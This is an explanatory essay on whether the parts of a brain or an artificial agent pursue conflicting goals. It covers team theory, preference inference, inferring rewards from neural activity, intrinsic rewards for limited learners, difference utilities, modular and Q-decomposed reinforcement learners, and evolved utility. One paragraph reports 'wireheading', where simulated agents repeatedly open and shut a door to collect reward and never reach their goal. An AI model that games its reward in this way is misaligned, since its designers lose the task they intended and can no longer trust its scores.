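Economists call a group a team if its members have different information and make separate decisions but share one goal. Jacob Marschak introduced the theory of teams to bring the cost of information explicitly into economics, and developed it with Roy Radner in works including *Economic Theory of Teams. Chapter 2* (1958). The theory typically limits members to a fixed amount of communication through fixed channels, much like the one-bit messages in the food-and-danger example.

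Two managers who own equal shares in a firm and care only about its profit can still give the owner opposite advice about an order. Suppose the sales manager knows how much a customer will pay, the production manager knows how much the order will cost, and each can send the owner only a "yes" or a "no". The sales manager will push for some orders that the production manager blocks, and an outsider might mistake this for a feud.

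The outsider could also mistake selfish employees for devoted ones. Team theorists have found pay rules under which employees who care only about their own pay send accurate and complete information, just as devoted employees would.

Detwarasiti and Shachter (2005), in *Influence Diagrams for Team Decision Analysis*, represented a team with common beliefs and preferences as one rational individual with imperfect recall. In the food-and-danger case, this individual would look at the food, write down "yes" or "no", and forget both the food and the note. The individual would then do the same for the danger and apply a fixed rule to the two notes. Forgetting would reduce the average payoff from 10/16 to 9/16, but there would be no second party to conflict with.

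An equilibrium among allies can still be a bad design, as when both parts always vote "no". The control theorists Yüksel and Saldi explain that if the team's expected cost is convex in its members' rules (roughly, shaped like a single bowl), looking for an equilibrium may be enough to find the best design, because there is no other low point to get stuck in. But a large class of team problems, including the food-and-danger problem, lacks this property. A biologist who found a brain's parts in equilibrium would therefore not know whether the brain was optimal, let alone what the parts' objectives were.

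### Odd goals or limited means

Each private objective in the example is the animal's objective with an average in place of the missing reading. We can therefore explain a comparator's votes by saying either that it has an odd goal and meets it perfectly, or that it has the animal's goal and limited means of pursuing it. When there is one unit of food and no danger, the animal wrongly retreats. A food part that valued *f* − *d* and could use both readings would change its vote, because approaching is worth 1, while a food part that valued *f* − 1 would gain nothing by changing.

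With the private objectives, neither part could do better by changing its vote in any of the 16 states, even if it could use both readings. With the common objective, this fails in one state, and the votes are in equilibrium only on average. This is an advantage for the private objectives, but only by a stricter standard than the design problem used. The design problem was to find the best average under a limit, and that limit prevents the food part from detecting that the danger is absent.

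Livnat and Pippenger put the word "selfish" in quotation marks when they described the agents in an optimal system. Livnat had promised a method for inferring conflict in a circuit designed for one purpose. Such a method can show that opposed objectives fit the best circuit, but it needs a further premise to show that only opposed objectives fit. The premise could be, for example, that an agent must be content with its output in every state, or that its objective can depend only on the signals it responds to. Either may be reasonable, but neither follows from the circuit's optimality, because every optimal circuit is also an equilibrium among agents with a common interest. Their result therefore shows that a single-purpose brain can be described as a set of conflicting agents, but not that it must be.

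### Why simplicity does not settle it

A natural response is to choose the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined that response in a more general setting in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asking whether a machine could work out what people want from their actions, given that people reason imperfectly.

The model divides a person into a reward function *R*, which scores each action in each state, and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A pair explains a behaviour π if *p*(*R*) = π. Any reward function can be part of an explanation of any behaviour, since a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π. More observation doesn't help identify the right pair, because the result already assumes that the observer knows what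 the person would do in every state.

Armstrong and Mindermann then measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Several absurd explanations turn out to be about as short as any explanation can be, because each consists of the behaviour itself and a few extra instructions. For the food comparator, they would be these:

| Goal | How the comparator pursues it |
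|---|---|
| None | It votes "yes" at *f* ≥ 2 whatever its goal |
| To vote "yes" at *f* ≥ 2 and "no" otherwise | Perfectly |
| To do the reverse | It always takes the option it values least |

If we explain a part's behaviour with a set of rewards and a planner that chooses the best option, we can also reverse the sign of every reward, have the planner choose the worst option, and predict the same behaviour. The second explanation is only slightly longer, so we can't use simplicity to tell a part that competently seeks food from one that hates food and always chooses the option it likes least.

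The result depends on the programming language, because a contrived language could make the sensible explanation the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations have short programs. They also argue, without proof, that a sensible account of a human being is much longer than the absurd ones because it has to specify the size of every bias. That argument is weak for a comparator, whose sensible explanations are also short. But if the sensible and absurd explanations are equally short, length still can't decide between them. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

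People often agree about what other people want. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that people must share assumptions that neither observation nor simplicity supplies. Bounded optimality is a possible source of such assumptions, since many apparent biases might be the best use of limited computation in some ancestral environment. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely hard to apply to people, and objected that human goals are not evolution's goals. The objection about goals doesn't arise in the food-and-danger example, because the animal's payoff is given. But both readings of the animal's parts are still possible even if we know the whole design is optimal for *f* − *d*.

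### Looking inside the parts

An observer who can inspect the mechanism has more evidence. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. Only one pair of cards in Bob's hand could beat hers, but his confidence suggests that he holds it. She calls. She may want his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by losing. Either goal could explain the call, even though the two are exact opposites in this hand.

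We might be able to tell what she wants from her decision procedure. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above a half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below a half, she seems to want him to win. This inference works only if we know what the quantities inside the procedure stand for. We know this in the example because the quantities are named, but the neurons in a brain have no such labels.

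Inspecting a comparator cannot reveal its goal, because it only tests whether *f* is at least 2 and calculates neither *f* − 1 nor *f* − *d*. A more complex part might carry a graded signal equal to *f* − 1, but that is also the best estimate of *f* − *d* for an ally with information only about the food. Better evidence of a private objective would be a part that registered the danger accurately, could use that information, and still voted on food alone.

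### What happens when conditions change

The two readings lead to different predictions if the parts can adjust. Suppose damage leaves the food part stuck on "yes". If the danger part keeps approving approaches up to *d* = 2, the animal's total falls from 9 to 6. A danger part that pursued the common objective would approve approaches only up to *d* = 1, which would raise the total to 8. A danger part whose objective was 2.5 − *d* would keep its limit at *d* = 2.

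Another test is to give the food part more capacity, so that it gets both readings, can compare them, and makes the final decision. With the common objective, it would approach whenever food exceeded danger, and the animal would earn the full 10. With the objective *f* − 1, it would approach whenever *f* was 2 or 3, even at *d* = 3, and the animal would earn only 8.

A real part's behaviour in these tests would depend on the process that adjusts it. A comparator with a fixed cut-off would keep behaving as before. Natural selection acting on whole animals would, given suitable mutations, favour the rule that serves the animal, as the common-interest reading predicts. But a part that learned from its own signal during the animal's lifetime might keep pursuing whatever that signal measured. Livnat and Pippenger emphasise the case where selection acts only on the collective, and in that case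 this test favours the common-interest reading.

The objective *f* − *d* stays the same throughout. Private objectives could also fit the new votes if the damage changed the danger part's objective from 2.5 − *d* to 1.5 − *d*, but an objective that shifts whenever another part changes is of little use for predicting the next change.

### Inferring an objective from neural activity

Chalk, Tkacik and Marre (2021), in *Inferring the function performed by a recurrent neural network*, developed a method that makes predictions of this kind for networks of neurons. They treat each neuron as an agent that chooses whether to fire. All the neurons share a reward, *r*, that scores each state of the network, and there is a cost for making a neuron's firing depend closely on its inputs. The network maximises

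$$L = \langle r(\sigma, x) \rangle - \lambda \sum_i I(\sigma_i;\, \sigma_{/i}, x).$$

Here σ is the pattern of firing across the network, *x* is the external input, and the angle brackets denote an average over time. The term *I* measures how much information neuron *i*'s firing carries about the external input and the firing of the other neurons, σ₍/ᵢ₎. The resource limit is a penalty on this information, weighted by λ, rather than a cap.

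If we know the reward, we can calculate the best firing rule for each neuron. Chalk and colleagues did the calculation in reverse, starting from the firing. For a network with no outside input, the answer is

$$r(\sigma) = k \sum_i \log \frac{p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_{/i})}{p(\sigma_i)} + C,$$

where *k* sets the scale and *C* is a constant that makes no difference to behaviour. A firing pattern gets a high reward if each neuron's state is much more likely given the others' states than it is in general. For networks with outside input, Chalk and colleagues searched numerically for the reward that best accounted for the observed activity.

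They tested the method on simulated networks whose rewards they had chosen. In one simulation, eight neurons earned a reward for firing exactly two spikes in response to one input and exactly six in response to another. This rule was hard to see in the neurons' individual responses, but the method recovered it. The inferred reward also predicted how the neurons would respond once they had adapted to the loss of one neuron, or to a change in how often each input appeared. These predictions became more accurate with more data.

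Another simulation showed how a shared objective can produce specialists. Seven neurons had to convey whether at least four of seven pixels were active. In the original conditions, all seven neurons responded identically. When Chalk and colleagues made active pixels rarer, the best network for the same task had two types of neuron, which differed in their responses and average firing rates. Someone who saw only the second network might think the two types had different goals.

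The third network had twelve neurons in a ring and earned a reward when exactly four neighbours fired together. Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible firing patterns, and each added neuron doubles that number, so Chalk and colleagues used an approximation that could handle larger networks. With this approximation, the activity no longer determined a unique reward, so they had to assume something about the reward's form. All three assumptions they tried gave a reasonable fit to the true reward, but only two led to correct predictions of how the network would respond to a stronger penalty on information.

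The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by fixing the planner in advance. It assumes that the network is exactly optimal, that each neuron's rule is the best one given how the rest of the network behaves, and that the penalty on information is the only explicit constraint. Any other penalty, such as one for the energy needed to fire, has to be part of the inferred reward. Under these assumptions, and without the approximation, there is generally only one solution, up to scale and an added constant.

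But the method also assumes that all the neurons share the same reward, so it would return a single reward for the whole network even if the neurons had opposed ones. Chalk and colleagues suggest that methods designed for several learning agents could relax this assumption. Researchers could then fit a shared reward and, separately, a set of private rewards to the same recordings, remove some neurons, and see which fit better predicts how the network adapts.

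### Goals as useful descriptions

We might accept private objectives because they help us predict or explain what a part does, even if other objectives would also fit its behaviour. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* points out that behavioural ecologists already use game theory in this way to study how animals forage and reproduce.

The philosopher Dennett defended treating neurons as "micro-agents" because it helps to explain how the brain reorganises itself. In remarks quoted in *Dennett on the selfish neuron etc*, he describes an experiment with two sutured digits. The brain regions that represented them shrank, then soon returned to roughly their earlier size after the sutures came out. In people who wear a blindfold for eight weeks, the visual cortex starts to adapt to touch. Dennett argued that a model of the brain has a major defect if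 its architecture can't explain such changes.

These examples are a better reason to treat neurons as agents than to think their goals are opposed. Neurons that competed for work might take over idle cortex, but so might neurons with a shared objective. In Chalk and colleagues' simulation, the neurons all had the same reward, and they still changed their responses when one of them was removed.

A goal is useful for prediction only if some behaviour is incompatible with it. The goal "to do whatever it does" fits every part, so it can't be used to predict anything. But the goal of approaching larger amounts of food is incompatible with a part that votes "yes" at *f* = 1 and "no" at *f* = 2. Similarly, no consistent ranking of three outcomes fits an agent that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A.

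By this standard, *f* − 1 is a good description of the food comparator in the intact circuit. It predicts every vote except the tie at *f* = 1, and we can use it without knowing anything about the danger comparator. It becomes less reliable once selection has had time to retune the circuit, because the constant 1 depends on when the danger comparator votes "yes". We would have more reason to attribute a private objective to a part if something kept that objective fixed while the rest of the brain changed, such as a learning signal that belonged to that part alone.

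## Why might a part that plans or learns poorly do better with a goal of its own?

Reinforcement learning is one way to give a part its own learning signal. A reinforcement learner tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. The designer writes the reward into the program, so nobody has to infer the learner's objective from its behaviour. The designer can also change only the reward and see whether the system does better or worse by the system objective.

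Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that a learner with limited computation often does better with a reward other than the obvious one, the system objective itself.

### A short-sighted planner

Suppose a mouse is at the left end of a passage, with food three squares to its right. The system objective is to reach the food in as few moves as possible. The mouse plans by comparing the rewards of its possible moves, but it can look only one move ahead. If its only reward is for food, it chooses between left and right at random until it is next to the food, because neither move brings a reward. On average it takes seven moves to reach the food, counting moves into the end wall, which leave it where it was.

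If the mouse also gets a small reward for entering a square it hasn't visited recently, it only needs to look one move ahead to see that the square on the right is new, so it walks straight to the food in three moves. A mouse that could look three moves ahead would also take three moves with food as its only reward.

New squares have no value under the system objective. The extra reward for visiting them helps only because the planner can detect it from further away than it can detect the food. In a passage with side branches, a far-sighted mouse with the same extra reward might explore the branches first, even though it could already see how to reach the food.

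Sorg and colleagues define the best reward for a particular agent as the one that makes the agent score highest by the designer's objective:

$$R^* = \operatorname{argmax}_{R \in \mathcal{R}} V\big(A(R,\theta),\, M\big).$$

Here $A(R,\theta)$ is an agent with reward *R* and other settings θ, which include its limits. *M* is its environment, *V* is its average score by the designer's objective, and $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate rewards. The agent tries to maximise *R*, but the designer judges *R* only by *V*. Since the designer's own reward is one of the candidates, the best candidate's *V* is at least as high as that of the designer's own reward.

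An unlimited planner needs no reward other than the designer's. With that reward, it finds the behaviour that scores highest on the designer's objective of all possible behaviours. A different reward could lead it to a behaviour that scores equally well, but not to a better one. This argument assumes that the planner can carry out any behaviour and always finds the best one. Sorg and colleagues, whose agents also had to learn how their world worked, offered the claim as a conjecture and tested it.

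Their first test used a simulated bird in a grid of three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. Whenever the bird ate the worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible, and the bird could always see where the worm was. The longest trip took six moves, eating took another step, and the reward came on the step after that, so the bird sometimes had to look eight steps ahead to find any reward.

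Sorg and colleagues varied the planning depth from 0 to 9 and, at each depth, searched for the best mixture of a reward for eating and a reward for taking an action that the bird had not recently taken in the same place. At depth 0 the bird acted at random, so no reward could help. From depth 8 up, the designer's reward was already as good as any. At the depths in between, the mixture helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two more steps ahead.

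In three more experiments, the bird had a nearly unlimited planning depth but a poor view or a poor model of its world. The table shows how many worms it ate per 1,000 steps.

| World | Random actions | Designer's reward | Best reward found | Reference agent without the handicap, or close to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm visible only from its own square | 6.0 | 0.009 | 74.5 | 115.3 |
| Dark room in the middle | 4.4 | 13.8 | 89.5 | 90.3 |
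| Strong wind in one square | 1.8 | 33.5 | 80.6 | 82.6 |

In the first of these worlds, the bird could not remember which corridors it had already checked. With the designer's reward, it did far worse than a bird that moved at random. The best reward put nearly seven times as much weight on neglected actions as on eating, which kept the bird searching.

In the second world, the bird could not tell the dark room's two squares apart. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side because its faulty model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. The best reward included a penalty for places where the model predicted badly, so the bird took the longer route around the room. In the windy world, a similar penalty kept the bird away from the wind. The reward that Sorg and colleagues had tuned for the dark room also worked well there, and the bird ate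 78.2 worms per 1,000 steps.

These results are compatible with the argument that, in the best design, every part behaves in a way consistent with sharing the system objective. That argument concerns which rule is best for a part to follow. A planner has to find its rule by planning, and a limited planner that pursues the system objective can find a worse rule than one that pursues something else. The private objective is also more than an interpretation of the planner's behaviour, because the program contains it and would keep pursuing it if the planner improved.

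The comparison somewhat favors the new rewards, because Sorg and colleagues searched for the best reward but generally left the agent's other settings alone. Finding the best settings as well was intractable. In a fifth experiment, where the learner had to swing up a jointed arm as quickly as possible, they also varied the resolution of the learner's information about the arm's position. A reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every resolution except the coarsest, and from many starting points it helped more than a finer resolution did.

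Finding a good reward also takes computation, which the agent's limit doesn't include. In the corridor experiment, Sorg and colleagues simulated the bird for 10,000 steps to evaluate each candidate reward. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards* points out that the exhaustive search in the earliest work on optimal rewards does not scale to large problems. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Lewis and Singh, 2010) presents a method that instead improves the reward gradually during the agent's lifetime. For animals, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues) treats evolution as the designer of their rewards.

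A badly chosen reward can distract an agent from its task. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) deals with "wireheading", in which an agent collects a reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Its agents must get through a locked door to reach a goal, and they also earn rewards for relieving simulated needs to explore, grasp things and open things. Shutting a door relieves the need to open things as much as opening one does, so an agent can keep that need low by opening and shutting the same door, and never reach the goal.

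The bird is a single learner, so its odd goal doesn't conflict with any other part's goal. When several parts learn at once, there is a different reason to give each its own reward.

### The difference a part makes

Suppose 101 parts each choose 0 or 1, and the system objective, *G*, is the number that choose 1. Each part should choose 1, but the parts begin by choosing at random and must learn this from their rewards. If every part's reward is *G*, a part's own choice changes its reward by 1, while the other hundred choices make the reward vary with a standard deviation of 5. The part needs about 200 trials of each action before the difference between the two average rewards is twice its standard error. Adding more parts increases this noise, so each part needs more trials.

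Wolpert and Tumer studied how to choose rewards for such systems. In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999), they looked for rewards that a part can easily learn to increase and that benefit the whole system whenever they do increase. One of their solutions is the "wonderful life utility", now usually called the difference utility. If *z* is the list of all the parts' actions, part *i*'s reward is

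$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z \text{ with } i\text{'s action replaced by a default}).$$

This is the difference that the part's action makes, compared with a fixed default action. In the example with 101 parts, if the default is 0, each part's reward is its own choice. The noise disappears, so one trial of each action is enough.

The second term depends only on the default and on what the other parts do. If part *i* changes its action from *a* to *b* while the others keep theirs, written *z*₋ᵢ, the second term cancels:

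$$D_i(b, z_{-i}) - D_i(a, z_{-i}) = G(b, z_{-i}) - G(a, z_{-i}).$$

When a part changes its action, its difference utility changes by the same amount as the system objective, *G*. A part that could work out exactly how its action affects *G* would choose the same action with either reward. The difference utility therefore helps only parts that have trouble learning this effect.

But the parts may rank each other's actions differently. Suppose *G* = 1 if at least one of two parts acts and *G* = 0 otherwise, as when either of two lookouts can raise an alarm. The parts rest by default.

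| First part | Second part | *G* | *D*₁ | *D*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acts | acts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| acts | rests | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| rests | acts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| rests | rests | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each part does best when it alone acts, because its action makes a difference only then. The parts conflict because they rank the two middle rows in opposite orders, but this doesn't hurt the whole, since *G* is 1 in both rows. If both parts rest, either one gains by acting, so that arrangement is not a Nash equilibrium. The other three arrangements are Nash equilibria, and *G* is at its maximum in all of them.

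The conflict comes from the choice of default. If the default is to act, *G* with the default is always 1, so both parts have the reward *G* − 1 and agree about everything. Each part's incentive to act or rest is the same as before. If we also subtract 0.1 from *G* for each part that acts, the parts conflict with either default. Each part prefers to be the one that acts if the default is to rest (0.9 against 0), but prefers the other to act if the default is to act (0.1 against 0). The system gets 0.9 whichever part acts.

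Conflict of this kind isn't needed for faster learning. The 101 parts learn much faster with the difference utility, which makes each part care only about its own choice. Two parts might disagree about which of them should choose 1 if only one could, but nothing in the system forces that trade, and they don't rank outcomes in opposite orders in any other way. In the alarm example, the parts do disagree about outcomes the system can reach, but the disagreement doesn't improve what they do.

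The conflict could become harmful if one part could interfere with another. Suppose the first part can block the second. If both would otherwise act, the first part's reward is 0. By blocking the second, it acts alone, and its reward rises to 1 if the formula treats the second part's rest as given. *G* doesn't rise, and it falls if blocking uses resources. A part's reward and *G* rise and fall together only when the formula accounts for everything the part's action changes, including the behaviour of other parts.

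Even without interference, the parts can get stuck in a poor arrangement. Wolpert (2003) showed in *Theory of Collective Intelligence* that if a part's own change raises its reward exactly when it raises *G*, the Nash equilibria are the arrangements in which no part can raise *G* by changing alone. This condition is Tsitsiklis's person-by-person optimality, and some poor arrangements also meet it.

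According to Wolpert, rewards of this general type have produced values of *G* up to orders of magnitude better in many experiments than giving every part *G* itself. The problems included sending packets through a network and Arthur's El Farol problem, in which people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only when it isn't crowded. These results are evidence that parts learn better from rewards of their own, but weaker evidence for conflict, because the experiments were designed to prevent parts from working at cross-purposes in ways that would hurt the whole.

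### One learner or one for each need?

In the alarm example, conflict is a side effect of how the designer measures each part's contribution. In experiments by Dulberg and colleagues, the parts had different goals from the start, and the conflict between them seemed to help the whole agent learn.

In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) simulated an animal that had to keep four internal levels, such as food and water, near a target of 5. Each level started at 0.5 and fell by 0.004 at every step. Each resource was concentrated in a different corner of a grid, so staying in one corner raised one level while the other three kept falling. The animal could see only the nine squares around it and had a single life of 30,000 steps in which to learn.

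One design used a single learner. It was a neural network that estimated the value of moving in each of four directions, counting later rewards for less than immediate ones. Its reward at each step was the reduction in a combined drive,

$$\text{drive} = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} (5 - h_i)^4},$$

where *hᵢ* is the current level of resource *i*. The other design had four smaller networks, one for each need. Each network received all the same information, but its reward depended only on its own level. To choose a move, the animal added up the four networks' values for each direction and took the direction with the highest total. Both designs had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters in all, so the modular design was not simply larger.

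Dulberg and colleagues first tuned the single learner, which did best when each step of delay halved a reward's value, and they used the same setting for the modular design. They then compared how much random exploration each design needed. A reinforcement learner usually starts by making many random moves, because otherwise it may settle on the first acceptable behaviour it finds. The single learner improved as the period of extra exploration grew towards 10,000 steps. The modular design did at least as well as the best single learners with almost no random moves.

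They suggested that the modules explore on each other's behalf, because when the animal acts on what one module already knows, another can learn something new. Suppose the food module values east at 3 and west at 1, while the water module values them at 0 and 1.5. The animal adds the values and goes east, because east totals 3 and west totals 2.5. The water module would have gone west, so it learns about squares it would not have chosen to visit. When food is plentiful and water runs low, the water module outweighs the food module, which then learns from the trip.

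In a second test, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the four levels at 20, a value new to both designs, halfway through the animal's life. The single learner became worse at controlling the other three levels and did not clearly recover, while the modular animal kept them stable. The modular animal had also reached a stable balance sooner before the change. These comparisons used 50 simulated animals of each type.

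*Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt*, the fuller study that followed in 2023, extended the comparison to various environments and larger numbers of needs. The modular agents again explored without outside prompting and coped better with change. They also kept their needs in balance as the number of needs grew. The study attributed the last two advantages to the modules' exploration and to a more efficient internal representation of the world.

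The modules' goals conflict in these experiments because the resources are in different corners of the grid. But the modular design also differs from the single learner in having separate networks, which might help even if they all had the same goal. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, agents had to navigate rather than balance several needs. Those with modular networks still coped better with unfamiliar conditions than those with undivided networks, even after the undivided networks had received much more training.

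The two designs in the 2022 experiments also had slightly different total rewards. With only one need, the formula for the drive reduces to the square of the gap, (5 − *hᵢ*)², so the modular animal was in effect reducing the sum of the squared gaps. Compare one level that is 2.5 below its target with two levels that are each 2 below theirs, with all other levels on target. The single learner's drive is 6.25 in the first case and about 5.7 in the second, so it prefers the second. The modules' drives add up to 6.25 in the first case and 8 in the second, so together they prefer the first. Dulberg and colleagues measured performance by the sum of the plain gaps, which is also lower in the first case (2.5, compared with 4). Some of the modular animal's advantage may come from having a total reward closer to this measure.

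Later work has taken up the idea but has not settled these questions. The 2025 review *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* describes the 2023 study as extending earlier models of bodily regulation with independent subagents that compete when the animal selects an action. The 2026 study *Giving AI agents a sense of control facilitates reinforcement learning* gives each subtask its own subagent and adds a "meta-agent" that coordinates them. Dulberg and colleagues had suggested a similar coordinator to replace their simple sum. Neither work repeats the original comparison, so the evidence that competing needs improve learning still comes mainly from the experiments of 2022 and 2023.

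### Learners that each expect to be in charge

Adding up the modules' values can also lead to poor choices. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied agents made of subagents that each have their own reward. A central arbitrator adds up the subagents' values for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The paper shows that the whole agent can choose poorly if each subagent uses a common learning rule called Q-learning, but that another rule, Sarsa, leads to the best overall behaviour.

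*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of what goes wrong. A mouse is at a junction with food on the left and water on the right. It can go left, go right, or wait, and going left or right ends the episode. Suppose food and water are each worth 1, and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9.

A Q-learner values an action by assuming that it will make the best choice for itself from then on. The food subagent therefore values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to go left on the next step. The water subagent also values waiting at 0.9, because it expects to go right. The arbitrator gets these totals:

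| Action | Food subagent's value | Water subagent's value | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

The mouse waits. The totals are the same on the next step, so it keeps waiting and never eats or drinks. Each subagent's forecast would be correct if that subagent were in charge, but the forecasts can't both come true.

The mouse can get stuck even when one goal is worth more than the other. If water were worth only 0.8, waiting would be worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, which is more than going left for 1. In general, if the two goals are worth *r*₁ and *r*₂ and each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by γ, the mouse waits forever when γ(*r*₁ + *r*₂) is greater than both *r*₁ and *r*₂. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. In larger worlds an agent can also move endlessly through a set of attractors without reaching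 a goal.

They proved that attractors can't occur if no subagent ever regards an action as worse than losing a turn. This condition might hold when an agent divides its time between separate jobs and every action either advances a job or has no effect on it. It rarely holds in navigation, where a step towards one goal is often a step away from another.

Sarsa corrects the forecast. After each action, a learner revises its estimate of that action's value towards a target, which combines the reward it has just received with the value of what comes next. For subagent *j*, with reward *rⱼ* and next state *x*′, the targets are

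$$\text{Q-learning: } r_j + \gamma \max_{a} Q_j(x', a), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r_j + \gamma\, Q_j(x', a'),$$

where *a*′ is the action that the arbitrator actually chooses next. If the mouse keeps waiting, both subagents learn that waiting leads only to more waiting, and its value falls towards 0. Once the total for waiting is below 1, the mouse goes left or right. If it goes left, the food subagent comes to value waiting at 0.9 and the water subagent at 0, so waiting stays below 1.

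The subagents' goals are as opposed under Sarsa as they were under Q-learning, since the food subagent still gains nothing from water and the water subagent gains nothing from food. The mouse starved because each subagent was wrong about who would control the mouse's next move. Correcting this error requires some communication, because the subagents must also be told the arbitrator's choice.

Laroche and colleagues proved that the repair is exact when every subagent sees the complete state and keeps a separate value for each state and action. Add up the subagents' Sarsa targets. The rewards add up to the total reward, and because the arbitrator always picks the action with the highest total value, the remaining terms add up to

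$$\gamma \sum_j Q_j(x', a') = \gamma \max_{a} \sum_j Q_j(x', a).$$

This is the Q-learning target for a single learner that receives the total reward, so the subagents' combined values change at each step exactly as that learner's would. If each subagent sees only part of the state, the proof no longer applies, and the subagents' values may never settle, because each subagent's values depend on what the others make the arbitrator do.

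Separate Q-learners can still do well in practice. In a simplified version of the video game Ms. Pac-Man, where the player collects fruit in a maze with 76 positions, they learned faster than several single-network designs and reached better solutions. Laroche and colleagues later experimented with the same game and found that separate Q-learners became very unstable when there was noise. Subagents that learned from the arbitrator's actual choices earned similar scores and tolerated the noise.

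Dulberg and colleagues' modules were also Q-learners, so each one valued its options as if it would control every later move. The steep discount on later rewards limits the resulting error but doesn't rule it out. In a version of the junction example with four equally good goals, the mouse would wait forever whenever γ was above 1/4, and Dulberg and colleagues used 1/2. Their animals still kept all four levels near the target, perhaps because a trip to one corner delayed meeting the other needs without ending the episode.

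The proof for Sarsa also helps narrow down where the modular animal's advantage came from. Each of its modules received all the information the single learner did. If the modules had used Sarsa and stored their values in tables, they would have behaved exactly like one learner trained on the sum of their rewards, and their separate goals would have made no difference. The advantage must therefore depend on the neural networks, the modules' mistaken forecasts, or the difference between the two designs' total rewards. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving both designs the same total reward and training the modules with Sarsa. If the modular animal still learned faster, its separate networks would explain the advantage. If it lost its lead, the useful exploration would have come from modules that each acted as if they were in charge.

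## What do economic models of the divided mind derive, and what do they assume?

Dulberg and colleagues chose the goals of their simulated animals' modules. In some economic models of people, natural selection determines the goals of the brain's parts. In others, those goals are already fixed, and a coordinator in the brain manages the parts. Some of these models explain why a good design would contain conflict, while others assume the conflict and derive the best way to manage it.

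### Why evolution might reward eating as well as surviving

Even if natural selection favours only the people who leave the most descendants, that doesn't explain why people enjoy food. They could care only about descendants and eat whenever they judged that eating would help. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, argued that this would be the best design only for a person who judged perfectly.

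In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a person can accept or reject an option such as a meal. The probability of success, which roughly means surviving long enough to reproduce, is *p* after accepting and *q* after rejecting. The person receives a signal about each probability but is limited to one rule for turning both signals into estimates. Ideally, a person would revise beliefs about migrating game quickly and beliefs about famine slowly, because famine can follow many good years. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that evolution can't build such detailed knowledge into a brain.

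Success gives the person a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. Accepting gives an extra *y*, whatever happens afterwards. If δ is the estimated advantage of accepting (the estimate of *p* minus the estimate of *q*), the person accepts when *y* + δ is above 0. Evolution "chooses" the *y* that makes success most likely, which satisfies

$$E[\,p - q \mid \delta = -y\,] = 0.$$

The person should be indifferent exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average. A taste for the option changes behaviour only when the choice is close, so the best *y* depends on whether the person's judgement is right in those borderline cases, not on whether it is right on average across all cases. If it is right in the borderline cases, the best *y* is 0, and only success needs to be rewarding. Otherwise, a taste or distaste for the option corrects the error.

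In one of their examples, *p* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the person perceives it exactly. The true *q* is always 1/3, but the person's estimate of it is pure noise between 0 and 1. When the two options seem equal, *p* averages 1/2, so accepting is better by 1/6 on average. The best *y* is 1/3, which raises the chance of success from 50% to about 52.5%. A person who knew *q* would succeed about 55.6% of the time.

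The same reasoning could explain fears that evidence doesn't dispel. Suppose that a snake-infested swamp kills one visitor in 1,000 and gives the others no warning, while a poisonous mushroom kills two eaters in 1,000 and makes the rest ill. The mushroom is deadlier, but nearly everyone who wrongly thinks it safe survives and learns from the illness. Someone who wrongly thinks the swamp safe keeps crossing it until a snake bites. Natural selection therefore favors a stubborn fear of snakes more than a stubborn fear of mushrooms.

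Liking a means to an end doesn't have to involve any error. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract from Simon Fraser University, describes a case where evolution has established that food is good and the individual knows where to find it. Someone who likes food and uses that local knowledge can make the best choice. Here, as with Sorg and colleagues' simulated bird, pursuing a goal other than the system objective serves that objective.

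### Temptation as part of the best design

A single taste for steak has to work in situations where people make different errors. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, rejecting the steak leads to success half the time, but the person's estimate of that chance is again noise between 0 and 1. The person always correctly perceives the chance of success after eating, which lies between 3/8 and 3/4 when the steak is in sight and between 1/8 and 1 when it is not. The average is 9/16 in both cases, but the perceived chance is a better guide to whether to eat when the range is wider. The best push towards eating is therefore 3/8 when the steak is in sight and 1/8 when it is not.

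If evolution can attach only one pleasure to eating steak, it can still produce both pushes. It sets the pleasure at 1/8 and makes refusing a visible steak cost 1/4. Now suppose that someone's estimated chance of success is 0.6 after steak and 0.9 after salad. The person's utilities are:

| | Eat the steak | Eat the salad |
|---|---|---|
| Steak out of sight | 0.725 | 0.9 |
| Steak in sight | 0.725 | 0.65 |

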